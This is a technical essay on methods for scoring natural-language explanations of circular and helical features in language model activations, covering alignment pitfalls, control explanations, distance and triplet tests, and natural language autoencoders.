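An alignment with enough free parameters can also produce the correct geometry by itself. The seven days are points in a plane, so they have 14 coordinates in total. The alignment above fits four numbers (an angle, a scale and two offsets) and chooses whether to reflect. A general linear map, which can also stretch and shear the predictions, fits six. If the alignment fits a separate point for each label, it fits all 14 coordinates, and any explanation that tells the days apart scores 1.

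We can calculate how much a fit gives away for free. Suppose a simulator assigns *n* labels to *n* positions at random, and the researcher fits a linear map with an offset from *p* predicted coordinates to the real points. Averaged over all random assignments, the R² on those labels is

*p* / (*n* − 1).

For seven days and two coordinates this is 2/6, so a meaningless order scores 0.33 on average. With six coordinates it scores 1 every time. Restricting the map to rotation, reflection, scale and offset lowers the average for a random order, but only to somewhere between 0.17 and 0.33. Even without that restriction, the average falls quickly with more positions, to 0.18 for twelve months and two coordinates and 0.04 for 150 character counts and six coordinates.

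Curved transformations of the predictions are even riskier. With the explanation that orders the days by twos, doubling every angle the simulator predicts puts every day in its correct place. Wednesday, for example, moves from one seventh of a turn to two sevenths. If the alignment may choose between an angle and its double, this wrong order scores 1. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance how many times the predictions may wind around the circle.

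Fitting on one set of texts and scoring on another doesn't solve this. Both sets contain the same seven days, so a table of seven points fitted on the first works equally well on the second. It protects against fitting noise in particular texts, but not against learning the labels. A stricter test holds out a whole day, fits the alignment on the other six and predicts the missing one. Calendar order still scores 1. A lookup table has no entry for the missing day, so it can only guess the average of the other six, and scores −0.36. The order by twos scores −0.96. (Doubling the angles would still rescue it, because doubling works for the missing day too.)

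A score should use a map fitted from the circle to the activations, because an explanation is supposed to predict the activations. Researchers often fit the reverse map, which can find a circle that isn't there when there are only seven days. Suppose the model has no weekday circle and gives each day its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Seven such points span six dimensions, and a linear map with an offset can send them to any seven targets. The reverse map would therefore fit calendar order perfectly, and also the order that steps two days at a time. A map from the circle to the activations would explain only a third of the variance for either order.

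### Control explanations

Three controls deal with most of these problems. I would treat a position score without them as uninformative.

The first control is an explanation that describes only when the feature is present, such as "days of the week", with the same prompt and answer format. Any position score it gets comes from the simulator's training, the prompt or the alignment. An explanation that describes a circle can get credit only for its improvement over this control. For weekdays the improvement might be close to zero, since any capable simulator can already put the days in order. That would be fair in one sense, because mentioning the order added no information. The method is more useful for features whose arrangement a reader couldn't guess from the topic.

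The second control keeps the wording but shuffles the order, for example "a seven-day circle running Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday". A simulator that follows the explanation should do badly. If it still scores near 1, it is ignoring the explanation. One shuffle isn't enough, because some orders resemble the calendar. Swapping Monday and Tuesday, for example, leaves an aligned R² of 0.80. The seven days have only 360 circular orders, so even a score that beats all the others would occur by chance 1 time in 360. Months and character counts have many more possible orders, so they allow far stronger tests.

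The third control is the lookup table, which sets a ceiling on the score. The researcher averages the real points for each day on the alignment texts and uses these averages as predictions on the scoring texts. Apart from sampling noise, no explanation that depends only on the day should do better. The ceiling can be well below 1. If we read the scatter of 0.65 radii that Gupta and colleagues found in web text as a root mean square distance, the best possible R² is 1/(1 + 0.65²), or 0.70, so an explanation that scores 0.65 on raw web text could be nearly perfect. Removing the effect of the preceding words reduces the scatter to 0.23, which would raise the ceiling to 0.95.

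If a description of the circle scores nearly as well as the lookup table, its score is justified, because it predicts seven positions from one rule. If the table scores much better, the real arrangement has some structure that the description leaves out.

### Explanation via regression

Several studies have measured fits of this kind by computing positions from known labels, without a verbal explanation or a simulator. Of these, the method that Engels and colleagues call explanation via regression comes closest to scoring an explanation. A researcher writes down some functions of the input text, fits a linear regression from these functions to the activation vectors, and reports the *r*², the share of the variance that the functions explain. The residuals show which part of the representation is still unexplained.

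Engels and colleagues studied prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", where the model has to produce a day that doesn't appear in the text. At the final token, the leading principal components showed no clear circle for the answer. They then fitted a yes-or-no function for each starting day and each number of days, 14 in all, and subtracted what these functions explained. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the remainder formed a very clear circle, arranged by the answer.

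They also built explanations step by step, fitting the current list of functions, plotting the errors by starting day and number of days, and adding a function for the pattern the errors followed. One addition was the pair cos(2π*x*/7) and sin(2π*x*/7), which represents the quantity *x* as a point on a circle. The same method helped them locate the calculation. In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at layer 28, the 14 functions explained 39% of the variance, and adding functions for the answer raised this to 73%. In a head at layer 15, adding them raised it only from 94% to 95%. They concluded that attention heads before layer 25 take no part in computing the answer.

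In this method, the list of functions serves as the explanation and the regression serves as the alignment. If someone translated a text explanation into functions, the *r*² would be its score, and no simulator would have to count days or characters correctly. But a high *r*² is easy to get, because the regression fits a separate coefficient for every function and every dimension of the activations. Yes-or-no functions for the seven days are a lookup table, so a high *r*² from them shows that the activations depend on the day, but not that they form a circle. Comparing those seven functions with the two circle functions is more informative. Both sets reach an *r*² of 1 on an ideal circle, but the circle functions reach only a third if the seven days have perpendicular directions.

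For their interventions, Engels and colleagues also fitted a map from activations to the ideal circle. They first reduced the activations to five principal components to avoid overfitting. Five components still give the map a lot of freedom when there are only seven days to fit. The stronger evidence for this circle comes from changing it and observing the model's answers.

### Numbers on a helix

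Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had 100 positions to work with instead of seven. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in addition problems. The first principal component rose roughly in a straight line with the number, and other parts of the representation repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore modelled the activation for a number *a* as a matrix *C* times the list

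*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), … , cos(2π*a*/*T*ₖ), sin(2π*a*/*T*ₖ)].

With one period *T*, this is an ordinary helix. They used up to four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), and using all four gives nine functions. To find *C*, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and fitted a linear regression.

Nine functions with free coefficients can explain little of the variance by chance when they are fitted to 100 numbers. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight functions contribute to the fit, and by the formula above they would explain about 8% of the variance on average if the numbers were in random order. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several of the controls that a text score would need. They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, where it did better than their principal component baseline. When they shuffled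 the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix no longer had any effect in the model. They also left out every number ending in 3, fitted a helix of period 100 to the rest, and checked where the missing numbers fell. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

The main test of the fits was to put the fitted vectors into the model and measure how far this restored its preference for the right sum. At the best layer, the real activations scored 8.34, the helix 7.21, and a fit using as many principal components as the helix has terms 6.13. A polynomial with the same number of terms scored 3.09. The polynomial is a useful control because it is as flexible as the helix but has the wrong shape. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models represent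 numbers.

### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich's test of the sphere they found in language models is the clearest example of holding out positions. For each of their 188 objects, they fitted the map from activations to sky positions on the other 187, then predicted the position of the one left out, which a lookup table could not do.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich use both the variance explained (R²) and the angular error. R² penalises predictions that fall inside the sphere, while the angular error ignores their length and is easier to interpret. Random guesses on a sphere have a median error of 90°, compared with 12° to 21° for the best fits in six of the seven models. Part of the angular error may come from the labels, because a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15° and they had to choose a centre for each.

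The fit has limited freedom because their main results use only the top eight principal components of the activations. With 188 objects, eight components would explain about 4% of the variance in shuffled sky positions, even with no held-out data. As a further control, they replaced their prompts about neighbouring objects with general ones such as "the age of X is estimated to be", and the fit in the top eight components almost vanished. The score therefore depends heavily on which texts the researcher chooses, as simulation scores do.

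The exception, gpt-oss-120b, shows why low scores need careful interpretation. Its activations gave a poor fit, but when asked directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects to within 1°. A model can therefore give accurate positions without representing them in the form that the regression tests. High scores also have a limit. Because the regression predicts sky positions from activations, a high R² shows that the activations contain the position, but it doesn't show that the sphere accounts for most of what they contain.

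### Character counts on a helix

Todd and colleagues fitted a helix to the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the layer 5 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that three principal components contained 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Two of the components rotated with the count, and the third rose almost steadily. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.86, lower than the 0.985 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

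Their ideal helix gives count *v* the coordinates

(cos(2π*v*/*T*), sin(2π*v*/*T*), *v*/*T*).

After Procrustes alignment, this explained 69% of the variance over individual tokens. Some of the remaining 31% must be scatter between tokens with the same count, which no explanation based only on the count could predict. This scatter could be measured as the variance left over when the average point for each count is used as the prediction.

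The helix used as a training target lies in three coordinates read off by linear probes, which were trained to give the cosine of the count, its sine, and the count itself. Probes trained to find a helix tend to show one, so an R² in those coordinates partly reflects how the probes were trained. The principal components are better evidence for the shape because they were chosen without reference to a helix.

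The score responds to changes in the model. Fine-tuning the model to break lines at the right width raised the R² from 0.69 to 0.73, and training the activations directly towards the ideal helix raised it to 0.93. But the model with the better helix broke lines less accurately, missing the target width by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.5 before either kind of training.

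Todd and colleagues' work on months includes a control that would work well for text explanations. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" partly with circles whose periods suit ordinary decimal numbers. Todd and colleagues measured the fit for every period from 2 to 60. Fine-tuning on the task raised the R² by 0.23 on average for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by about 0.04 for the others. A researcher could test an explanation that specifies a period, such as "repeats every ten", by replacing the ten with other numbers and checking that the score falls.

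## Scoring predicted distances and orderings between texts

A researcher can ask the simulator how texts relate to each other instead of asking for an angle or coordinates. For example, given the explanation and three texts that mention Sunday, Monday and Thursday respectively, the simulator predicts which two texts lie closest together in the feature's subspace.

No published study seems to have scored text explanations of circles or curves with such questions. The formulas come from psychology and neuroscience, and the closest work on language models used known labels. The weekday figures below are again calculated for an ideal circle of radius one.

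### Why the axes don't matter

Suppose we rotate or reflect the points with a matrix *Q* and shift them by *c*. The distance between the points for texts *i* and *j* becomes

‖(*Qz*ᵢ + *c*) − (*Qz*ⱼ + *c*)‖ = ‖*Q*(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)‖ = ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting the positions doesn't change the distances between them. Changing the scale multiplies every distance by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The researcher therefore doesn't need to fit an alignment, and a wrong explanation can't get a higher score from the fitting. If the simulator puts the seven days in a random order, the correlation between its distances and the real ones is 0 on average. A linear alignment gave the same random order an R² of 0.33.

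The distance between two texts' vectors depends on how strong the feature is in each text, as well as on position around the circle. Two Wednesday vectors of lengths 3 and 1 are 2 apart, which is further than any two days on the unit circle. The researcher should scale the vectors to length one or compare texts where the feature is about equally strong.

The surrounding text also affects distances. Given the scatter that Gupta and colleagues found in web text, two texts about the same day typically lie 0.92 apart, about as far apart as neighbouring days, so it is better to compare different days within the same excerpt.

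### Triplet accuracy and distance correlation

Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, asked crowd workers whether one object was more similar to a second or to a third, and built a map of the objects from the answers. With a simulator in place of the crowd, let *d*ᵢⱼ be the real distance between texts *i* and *j*, and *d̂*ᵢⱼ the distance the explanation implies. The triplet accuracy is the share of triplets for which

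(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢₖ)(*d̂*ᵢⱼ − *d̂*ᵢₖ) > 0,

meaning that the simulator picks the text that is really closer to *i*. A predicted tie counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

Asking which two of three texts are closest, which is the same as asking for the odd one out, lowers the chance level to one third. But a model that tends to pick the same position can score above that. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on odd-one-out tasks, where always picking the same position could score 0.35 on one task and 0.39 on another. Presenting each triplet in every order removes this advantage.

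Odd-one-out answers can also be converted back into similarities. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that a third object is the odd one out, averaged over all possible third objects. With ties split evenly, this gives 0.8 for days one apart on the weekday circle, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart, so the similarities preserve the order of the distances even though the simulator never gave a number.

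If the simulator gives numbers, a second score is the correlation between *d*ᵢⱼ and *d̂*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of texts. This method comes from *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which addressed a problem much like that of arbitrary axes. Neuroscientists wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models but didn't know which model unit corresponded to which recording channel. Comparing tables of distances avoids the need to match units to channels. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, recommend a rank correlation when the two sets of distances may not be linearly related, and describe a significance test that shuffles the labels.

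The choice of correlation matters when an explanation predicts many ties. Suppose an explanation predicts only that Saturday and Sunday are close together, and treats all other pairs of days as equally far apart. If Saturday and Sunday have the smallest of the 21 measured distances, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.37, while Kendall's τ_A, which gives no credit for ties, is 0.10. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield et al., 2014) recommends τ_A in such cases because other coefficients overrate models that predict ties.

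### Choosing triplets that separate a circle from a line

On the weekday circle, days that are one, two and three apart lie at distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, so Sunday is closer to Monday (0.87) than to Thursday (1.95). On a line that runs from Monday to Sunday, Sunday is closer to Thursday (three steps) than to Monday (six steps). If the seven days are unordered clusters, all equally far apart, neither day is closer to Sunday.

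Most questions are much less useful. The seven days allow 105 questions of this form, and the circle gives a definite answer to 84 of them. The line gives the same answer to 68 of these, for example that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Only the other 16 can tell the two shapes apart:

| Arrangement the simulator uses | Accuracy, 84 questions | Accuracy, 16 separating questions | Distance correlation |
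|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in calendar order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line from Monday to Sunday | 0.81 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Circle ordered by twos | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Seven unordered clusters | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |

Here, an explanation with the wrong shape still has a respectable accuracy of 0.81. A researcher should therefore write down the rival shapes first, work out what each one predicts, and report the accuracy on the questions where those predictions differ.

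No single set of questions works against every rival. The 16 questions can't distinguish the order by twos from guessing, although the full set of 84 can. A line that runs from Sunday to Saturday also gets the Sunday question right, because it places Monday next to Sunday. Ruling out every line requires questions about every place where someone could cut the circle. If the rival is two clusters, working days and weekend, a good question is whether Friday is closer to Saturday, as the circle predicts, or to Monday, as the clusters predict.

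The separating questions that compare a distance of 0.87 with one of 1.95 are the safest, because noise is less likely to reverse the real answer. There are four of them for each place where the circle could be cut. For the character count, the counts from 1 to 150 allow about 1.65 million questions, far more than anyone needs, so the researcher has to sample them. A random sample would be mostly easy questions.

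### What simulators do without an explanation

A language model's similarity ratings can be enough to recover a circle. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours and pairs of musical tones (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 2023). A map of GPT-4's colour ratings showed the colour wheel, and GPT-3's tone ratings formed a helix with one turn per octave. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.89 for colours and 0.92 for pitch.

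That is encouraging for the method, but nobody had told the models about a wheel or a helix. A simulator could likewise judge weekdays correctly without using the explanation, so the triplet score needs the same control explanations as a predicted angle.

General knowledge can also lead the simulator to wrong answers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that language models' similarity ratings for numbers mix numerical distance with how many digits differ. They tested this in a practical setting, using triplets much like the ones needed here. For example, they asked whether a concentration of 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to 785. The answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Over thousands of three-digit triplets, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong number 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02%. With a weak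 simulator, a correct explanation of the character count could score lower because of such mistakes.

### Turning a shape into a distance function

The most developed way of comparing shapes through distances is Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS), from Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. SMDS uses labels rather than text explanations, but it shows how to make a claim such as "these values lie on a circle" testable.

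Each text has a label *y* between 0 and 1, such as the date as a fraction of the year. A hypothesis about the shape becomes a formula for the distance between two labels, where δ is the difference |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|:

| Hypothesis | Distance |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) |
| Unordered clusters | 0 for the same label, 1 otherwise |

Logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle cover values that cluster at one end of their range. If the weekdays are labelled 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on, the circle formula gives the distances 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 used above.

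SMDS then finds points with those distances and fits a linear map *W* from the activations *x* to the points. Finally, it computes the stress on texts kept out of the fit:

*S* = Σ (‖*Wx*ᵢ − *Wx*ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ²,

where both sums run over pairs and *d*ᵢⱼ comes from the hypothesis. Zero is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so higher is better.

They tried this on prompts about three people, where the model had to say, for instance, who took a bus first. The main models were small ones from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the best shape was nearly always the same in all of them:

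| Subject of the prompts | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|
| Dates, asking who was first or oldest | Circle |
| Dates, asking who did something in a given season | Clusters |
| Times of day | Circle |
| Events of the twentieth century | Semicircle |
| Durations, and how often something happens | Logarithmic line |

The first two rows use the same kind of dates, so an explanation of how a model represents dates may be right for one question and wrong for another. Tiblias and colleagues note that they spaced their labels for durations and frequencies logarithmically, which may have produced the result in the last row.

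Tiblias and colleagues also warn that the scores for different shapes are often close. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and clusters 0.46. In cross-validation, the winning shape was usually not clearly better than those ranked second to fourth. Establishing a clear winner took 500 rounds of resampling, and repetition makes a small gap more certain but not larger. The researchers suggest that models may hold several valid arrangements at once, but geometry could also explain part of the closeness. If dates are spread evenly over a year, only a quarter of pairs are more than half a year apart. Beyond that point, dates get closer together again on the circle but keep moving apart on the line. Like the easy triplets, the other pairs do little to distinguish the two shapes.

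With two labels, such as warm and cold months, any shape fits, because two points have only one distance between them.

Tiblias and colleagues also shuffled the labels as a control. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this lowered the circle's score by 0.93, to about 1.0, which is still higher than the score for clusters with the correct labels. The raw scores of different shapes therefore don't share a common zero, and each shape needs its own shuffled baseline. For times of day in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, shuffling lowered the circle's score by only 0.07, which makes that circle much less convincing than the one for dates.

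SMDS also fits a map from the activations to the shape, and a map fitted in that direction can find a circle in seven unrelated points. This is less likely with dates because there are so many of them. A researcher scoring an explanation of the weekdays would do better to compare the predicted distances directly with those measured in the feature's subspace, without fitting a map.

### When the shape belongs to a related concept

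Even when one shape clearly scores best, the score does not determine which concept the shape represents. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined this problem for two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. If activations form a shape ordered by the last digit, the model might instead be representing the product 21, which determines that digit.

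Before running any experiments, Kumar and colleagues listed the related concepts for 46 of the 108 concepts they studied, and they tested ownership only for those 46. They measured how strongly the activations supported the best-fitting shape over a smooth curve with no repeating part, and called this margin *g*. They then removed the directions that carry the related concepts, fitted the shapes again and got a new margin *g*⊥. The shape counts as owned by the concept if

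Δ = *g* − *g*⊥ < 0,

so the support has to grow once the related concepts are gone. Otherwise it counts as inherited.

Out of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, concept and preprocessing, 19% had an owned shape and 81% had an inherited one. Only 46 passed all four tests, which required that the shape be owned, that it be well supported, that the concept be decodable and that the model's output depend on the shape. The shape for the last digit of a product was inherited in every case.

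This standard is strict because removing the directions for 3 × 7 also removes whatever follows from it, so a last digit could hardly pass. An explanation judged "inherited" may therefore still be true, and the verdict depends on which related concepts are on the list. The verdict does mean that a good fit alone isn't enough to credit one concept over another.

Triplets can test this without removing anything. If the shape follows the last digit of the answer, 23 × 17 should be closer to 29 × 19 than to 23 × 18, because 391 and 551 both end in 1. If it follows the product of the units digits, 23 × 17 should be closer to 23 × 18, because 21 is much closer to 24 than to 81. Similarly, comparing a line of 42 characters and ten words with one of 40 characters and five words and another of 60 characters and ten words can separate a character count from a word count.

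A well-chosen set of texts can separate the concepts for all pairs at once. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used 256 images that varied in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation, and built a table of predicted distances for each property, with circular distances for orientation. The tables were almost completely uncorrelated with each other, so a high correlation with one couldn't be explained by another.

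### Intruder tests

All the scores so far measure how well an explanation predicts something. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, score latents without an explanation. They show a person or a language model five texts, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which one doesn't. A latent can therefore score well even if nobody can put its meaning into words. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 latents, people averaged 64%, and their scores for individual latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

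This measures the latent, whereas triplet accuracy is supposed to measure the explanation. It also tests only presence, since four weekday texts and one about the weather don't show how the days are arranged.

Paulo and Belrose tried a version of the task that comes closer to testing position. All five texts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the latent's activation range than the other four. If activation were simply a matter of degree, a weak text among strong ones should be as easy to spot as a strong text among weak ones. Llama 3.1 70B found the weakest text among the strongest 51% of the time, but found the strongest among the weakest only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance.

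The same test could use positions instead of strengths, with four texts from one stretch of the character-count curve and an intruder from another. Running it on the same texts with and without the explanation would show how much the explanation adds to what a simulator can work out from the texts alone.

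## Scoring by rebuilding the activation from the explanation

Before a simulator can predict angles or distances, a researcher has to find the feature and decide what the simulator should predict about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that skips both steps. A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation vector in English, and the score measures how well a second model rebuilds the vector from the description.

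No published study seems to have tried this method on a circle or a curve. The published results below are for other kinds of features, and the weekday figures are calculations for an ideal circle of radius one.

### From vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation vector *h*, taken from one layer at one token, in place of a word in its prompt. It then writes four or five short passages about the vector, which form the text *z*. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z* and outputs a vector, AR(*z*).

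Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one and train both models to reduce the average squared error,

*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

The score is again the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with *L* as the prediction error. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) shows that when both vectors have the same fixed length, the error depends only on the angle between them. The score is therefore unaffected by the length of the whole vector, but it still depends on how large the weekday part is relative to the rest.

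Plain copies of the model produced nonsense because the verbalizer had never been trained on inputs with an activation vector in place of a word, so the first of the two training stages is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

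The second stage uses no summaries. The verbalizer writes explanations of activation vectors, and reinforcement learning makes explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same pairs of explanations and vectors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had at the end of the warm start, since the reconstruction loss doesn't require readable English. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

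The verbalizer does the explainer's job, and the reconstructor does the simulator's. The reconstructor outputs a whole vector, so the method doesn't assume one number per token or require anyone to choose an axis or align the predictions. However, each explanation covers a single activation vector, whereas an explanation in simulation scoring covers a feature across many texts.

### What the text leaves to the reconstructor

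Suppose the vector comes from the word "Tuesday". If the explanation contains that word, the reconstructor can output the right point without any mention of a circle. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's early and middle layers, so it already has the weekday circle in its weights. Adding "the seven days lie on a circle" to every weekday explanation wouldn't raise a well-trained reconstructor's score, because a sentence that is the same for all seven days doesn't help identify the day.

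Like the average score of seven one-day latents, the FVE would stay the same if the model arranged the days in another order or didn't arrange them in a circle. A reconstructor trained on that model would learn its arrangement and still map "Tuesday" to the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the autoencoders "cannot provide insight into structural properties of model processing" and giving the geometry of representations as their first example.

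The score doesn't even require the right day names. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score depends on which words carry which meaning. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "Tuesday" and "Friday" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, the two changes cancel:

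(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where AV is the verbalizer. Every vector comes back exactly as before, although a human reader would now get the wrong day for two days of the week. The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders do this, only that a high FVE can't rule it out.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the related objection that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation without describing what the activation does. Their example is a model that works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how the model got there. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, both would score the same. They note that real activations contain more than Texas, so real scores would differ somewhat. Similarly,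 "Tuesday" and "the point one seventh of a turn after Monday" pick out the same vector, but only the second describes the circle.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then test with other methods, and they don't claim that their objective ensures the explanations are true. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where the tool matters most, as when an auditor wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested. Their reply is weaker for the weekday circle, because a researcher can measure the positions of the seven days and compare them with any sentence about their arrangement. The objection to using the FVE for that comparison still applies.

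### When the feature is a small part of the vector

Even the day itself may barely affect the score. Suppose we score only weekday tokens, and the plane of the weekday circle holds 2% of the variance of their activation vectors. The 2% is an assumption for the example. The squared error splits into a part inside the plane and a part outside it, so

FVE = 0.02 × FVE(plane) + 0.98 × FVE(rest).

If the reconstructor reaches 0.70 outside the plane, different arrangements of the days give:

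| Where the reconstructor puts the days | FVE in the plane | FVE of the whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Each day in its place | 1 | 0.706 |
| Each day one place late | 0.25 | 0.691 |
| Every day at the centre | 0 | 0.686 |
| Circle ordered by twos | −1 | 0.666 |

A reconstructor that ignores the day completely loses only 0.02. In ordinary text, where few tokens are weekdays, the loss would be even smaller.

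Two autoencoders with nearly the same FVE can differ greatly in how many of their claims are plausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the summaries in the warm start with deliberately implausible ones. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, versus 0.70 for the standard version, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, versus 7.6%.

Small gains can still influence training, because reinforcement learning compares several explanations of the same vector. But the explanations have limited length, so a detail worth 0.02 may be left out to make room for details worth more. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this in Qwen3-8B. Mossing also co-wrote the original paper. In the first 100 of 500 training steps, the explanations improved on every test. After that, they became less useful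 for working out when a book was written and less likely to mention a plausible technique for a maths problem, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced this information with details that help reconstruction more. If so, training could also remove a weekday from the explanations.

### Measuring the error inside the plane

One remedy would be to count only the error inside the feature's own subspace. This is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested it on explanations from these autoencoders. Let *P* be the projection onto the weekday plane. The restricted score is

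FVEₚ = 1 − Σ ‖*P*(*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ)‖² / Σ ‖*P*(*h*ₜ − *h̄*)‖²,

where *ĥ*ₜ is the rebuilt vector at token *t*, both sums run over weekday tokens, and *h̄* is the average of the real vectors at those tokens. The plane should come from separate texts, for example from the average activation vector for each day.

The middle column of the table above shows this score. The four cases differ by up to 2 on it, but by at most 0.04 on the ordinary FVE. The score also needs no alignment, so if a reconstructor puts every day one place late, no fitted rotation can remove that error.

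In natural text, an explanation that describes the preceding words well could raise the restricted score without containing the day, because those words also move the points. To remove this effect, a researcher could swap all seven days into each excerpt, as Gupta and colleagues did, then explain and rebuild all seven vectors. The researcher would then subtract the average of the seven from both the real and the rebuilt vectors. The verbalizer produces about 500 tokens per vector, so a hundred excerpts with seven versions each would take about 350,000 tokens.

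The researcher would also have to find the circle again. Each autoencoder released for open models works at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B. The clearest evidence for the weekday circle comes from other models, so the circle might be weak or absent at the autoencoder's layer.

The restricted score measures whether an explanation specifies the position. It still doesn't reward describing the circle, because "Tuesday" alone can score 1. A presence-only control, such as "the text names a day of the week", should score about 0 if the day comes from the verbalizer's text.

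The character count would be a harder test than the weekday. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations sometimes quote the input, and quoting "Tuesday" is enough to identify the day, but the number of characters since the last line break isn't written anywhere in the input. To score well in the count's six-dimensional subspace, the verbalizer would have to state the count, for example as "about 40 characters into the line", and the reconstructor would have to convert that phrase into a position on the curve.

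### Editing the day in the text

A second proposal is to change the day throughout the explanation, say from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", and see where the rebuilt vector moves. The researcher rebuilds the vector from each version and projects the difference onto the plane, then compares it with the real difference, found by making the same replacement in the source text. On the ideal circle, the rebuilt point should move 51.4° in the direction the days advance.

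Edits that change the day by one, two or three days can test the arrangement of all seven. If the days lie in order around a circle, larger changes should move the point further, whereas all three changes would move it equally far if each day had its own perpendicular direction. The researcher should measure these distances in the six dimensions that the seven average vectors can span, because a plane chosen to show a circle may hide differences in the other dimensions.

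Two controls would make the test more convincing. Changing an unrelated word should not move the point. Changing "early on Tuesday" to "late on Tuesday" should move it only slightly, because clock times barely shifted the real points in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. A much larger movement would mean the reconstructor fills the gaps between days with positions the model doesn't use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made edits of this kind for other features. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits, habits and carrots in several places. The researchers changed these to mice, houses and cheese, rebuilt the vector from both versions, and used the difference to steer the model towards rhymes with "mouse". Changing every related word matters because the reconstructor could recover the original from a single leftover "rabbit".

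Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a connection between words and regions of activation space, but argue that they don't show whether the activation plays the role the words describe. In the weekday test, the researcher wants to measure the connection between words and positions, but the result describes the reconstructor. An explanation that contains only "Tuesday" doesn't describe a circle, even when edits to it trace one out.

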